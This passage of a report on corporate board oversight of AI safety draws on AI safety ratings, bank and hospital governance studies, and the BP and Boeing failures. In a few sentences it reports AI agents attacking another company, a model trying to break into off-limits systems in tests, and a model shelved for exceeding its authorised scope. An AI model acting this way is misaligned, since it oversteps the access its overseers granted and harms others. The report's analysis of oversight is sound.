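Several groups grade developers on safety, and some include governance in their assessments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, publishes an *AI Safety Index* in which a panel of experts grades companies in six areas. Its criteria for governance include a company's legal structure and how it treats whistleblowers. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scores how well companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they assign responsibility for them. The table gives overall results because neither group publishes a score for board oversight alone.

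| Developer | *AI Safety Index*, summer 2025 | *AI Safety Index*, winter 2025 | SaferAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | 20% |
| Meta | D | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | D | 18% |

The ratings place the same companies at the top and give even those companies poor scores. But the scores depend heavily on what companies publish. A company would get little credit for a strict schedule of reserved matters that it kept unpublished, and could score well for a while on a well-written framework that its managers ignored.

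OpenAI was near the top of both lists in 2025, and its agents attacked another company the following July. One incident can't show that a rating was wrong, especially one as modest as a C+. But nobody has shown that developers with better scores have fewer accidents, and five companies are too few to test this.

In September 2026, the coalition Not For Private Gain checked 20 of OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general. It rated five "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant", the latter mostly because it had seen no sign of a breach. It rated three "potentially noncompliant", including the rule that directors consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. The coalition rated the commitment on the committee's power to require safeguards "compliant" based on Kolter's testimony. This rating establishes that the committee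 has used its power, but does not show whether it used it well.

The campaign website OpenAI Report Card was harsher in November 2026, judging that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It does not explain how it scores. It also claims that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams in about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. If so, it would help to know whether the SSC agreed to dissolve them, because its members depend on such teams for information.

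### Banks

Banks offer some of the best data on risk oversight, because many similar companies went through the same crisis in 2008. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli studied more than 70 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each company's risk management was. The index included whether the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives, how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how active and experienced the board's risk committee was.

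Banks with a higher score before the crisis had fewer bad loans and performed better during it. They also had lower tail risk, which the study measured by how far a bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to rule out the possibility that cautious banks simply choose stronger controls. They adjusted for size and governance, and also looked at changes within the same bank over time. The second method removes the effect of constant differences between banks, but not of a change in a bank's attitude to risk. A bank that becomes more cautious may promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest loans in the same year, and the sale would then look like a result of the promotion.

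The reporting line may also matter. Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012) that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than the chief executive did better in 2007 and 2008. This too is a correlation, and it concerns returns to shareholders.

The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the financial crisis, allowed a better test of cause. It required listed bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Lakshmi Balasubramanyan and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to change with banks that already complied, and banks just above each threshold with banks just below it. It found no effect on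 risk from either requirement.

The two sets of results can both be right. A bank that wants to control risk gives its risk officer pay, status and access, while a bank that acts only because the law requires it may create a committee and change nothing else. Regulators may also have been watching every bank so closely after 2008 that a new committee could add little. Either way, the Dodd-Frank result is a reason for caution about the White House accord, which asks AI companies to designate a board committee but doesn't give that committee power to hold back a model.

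### Hospitals

Hospital studies are more relevant to safety because they measure whether patients get the right treatment and whether they die. *Board Engagement in Quality* (Joanna Jiang and colleagues, 2008) reports a survey of hospital chief executives, about three-fifths of whom said their board had a committee on the quality of care. Hospitals with such a committee were more likely to use other oversight practices and had lower death rates for six common conditions.

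The study compared hospitals at one point in time, so it can't show that the committees saved lives. A well-run hospital with money to spare may have both a committee and good doctors. The study also relied on chief executives to describe their own boards, and they had reason to describe them favorably.

More than 700 board chairs of American nonprofit hospitals answered a survey by Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein, reported in *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010). Fewer than half of the boards put quality of care among their top two priorities. Boards gave quality more attention at hospitals that followed recommended treatments more often.

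The study's most worrying result was that no chair of a hospital with poor results rated its performance as worse than that of a typical American hospital, and 58% rated it as better. Those chairs could have looked up published comparisons, which directors of AI companies often don't have.

*Hospital Board and Management Practices Are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance on Clinical Quality Metrics* (Thomas Tsai and colleagues, 2015) combines surveys of hospital boards and front-line managers in the United States and England. Managers monitored clinical quality better where boards paid more attention to it, and hospitals with better management gave better care. This suggests that boards might affect patient care through managers, although good managers could also teach a board what to ask.

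Later work in England gives more detail but no firmer proof of cause. *How Do Hospital Boards Govern for Quality Improvement?* (2017), by Lorelei Jones and colleagues, covers 15 healthcare organisations. The boards that handled quality best used data to find things to improve, while others used it mainly to reassure themselves that they were meeting targets.

### BP and Boeing

Before the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people in April 2010, BP had a board committee covering safety and had received a detailed warning about what such a committee could miss.

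In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP's board had monitored safety using information from corporate managers, and that there was a large gap between what they believed and what was happening in the refineries. BP had taken falling injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe, but those rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and car accidents, which have little to do with the risk of an explosion.

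BP then appointed an independent expert to report to the board on its progress, but the expert covered only the American refineries, not offshore drilling. On the day the Deepwater Horizon exploded, executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board to mark seven years without an accident that made a worker miss work. That evening the crew misread a pressure test on the well. A board committee in London could not have caught that mistake, but it might have asked who checked such tests.

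Afterwards BP evidently decided that another committee would not be enough, and it set up a central safety department with its own staff in the operating units and the authority to intervene in their work.

Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee in August 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes and before a Delaware court criticised its earlier oversight. On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that secured it, and the company had no record of the removal.

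The committee's responsibilities included manufacturing as well as design, so the failure fell within its scope. The next month, an expert panel convened by the Federal Aviation Administration reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff on safety culture. A committee that hears mainly from senior managers would have trouble seeing that disconnect.

These cases show that a board safety committee does not always prevent serious failures. They can't show how often one succeeds, because nobody investigates accidents that were avoided. Many companies with similar committees have had no disaster, and Boeing might have had more failures without its own. The cases are more useful for showing how poorly placed the committees' sources were, since in both companies the information came from people far senior to the drilling crew or factory workers.

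### Which findings could apply to AI companies

The size of the effects in banks and hospitals almost certainly won't carry over to AI developers. A large hospital treats thousands of patients a year, so its board can see whether death rates are rising. An AI developer releases only a few major models a year, each different from the last, so its board has no comparable rate to track. Practices that improve a hospital over five years may also work too slowly for a company whose models become far more capable in six months.

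The lesson from BP applies more easily to AI companies, because any board can watch the wrong number. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in its cyber misuse tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Directors who saw only those figures would not learn what the models do when nobody asks them to cause harm. OpenAI tested that separately and found that Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break into off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

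Directors can draw the wrong conclusion even from the right number if they treat it as a trend. Weeks after those results, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope. A board needs fresh results for each version, because a problem fixed in one may return in the next.

The bank studies also give Larkmoor some reason to pay its head of safety well and have her report to the committee. Neither study proves that these steps work, but they cost little and don't depend on anything specific to banking. The case for creating a committee and doing nothing else is much weaker.

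There are so few large developers that researchers will probably never be able to compare them statistically. They could learn more by reconstructing individual decisions, if companies let them, but none of the assessments in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers how directors use the results.

Larkmoor could run its own experiment in the meantime. Airports test security staff by sending through bags containing fake weapons. An auditor could similarly plant a realistic but harmless warning, such as a log showing contact between agents that should be isolated, and record how many days it takes to reach the committee and how much of it remains after being summarized. Larkmoor could repeat the test after changing its reporting rules to see whether the change had helped, without waiting for an accident.
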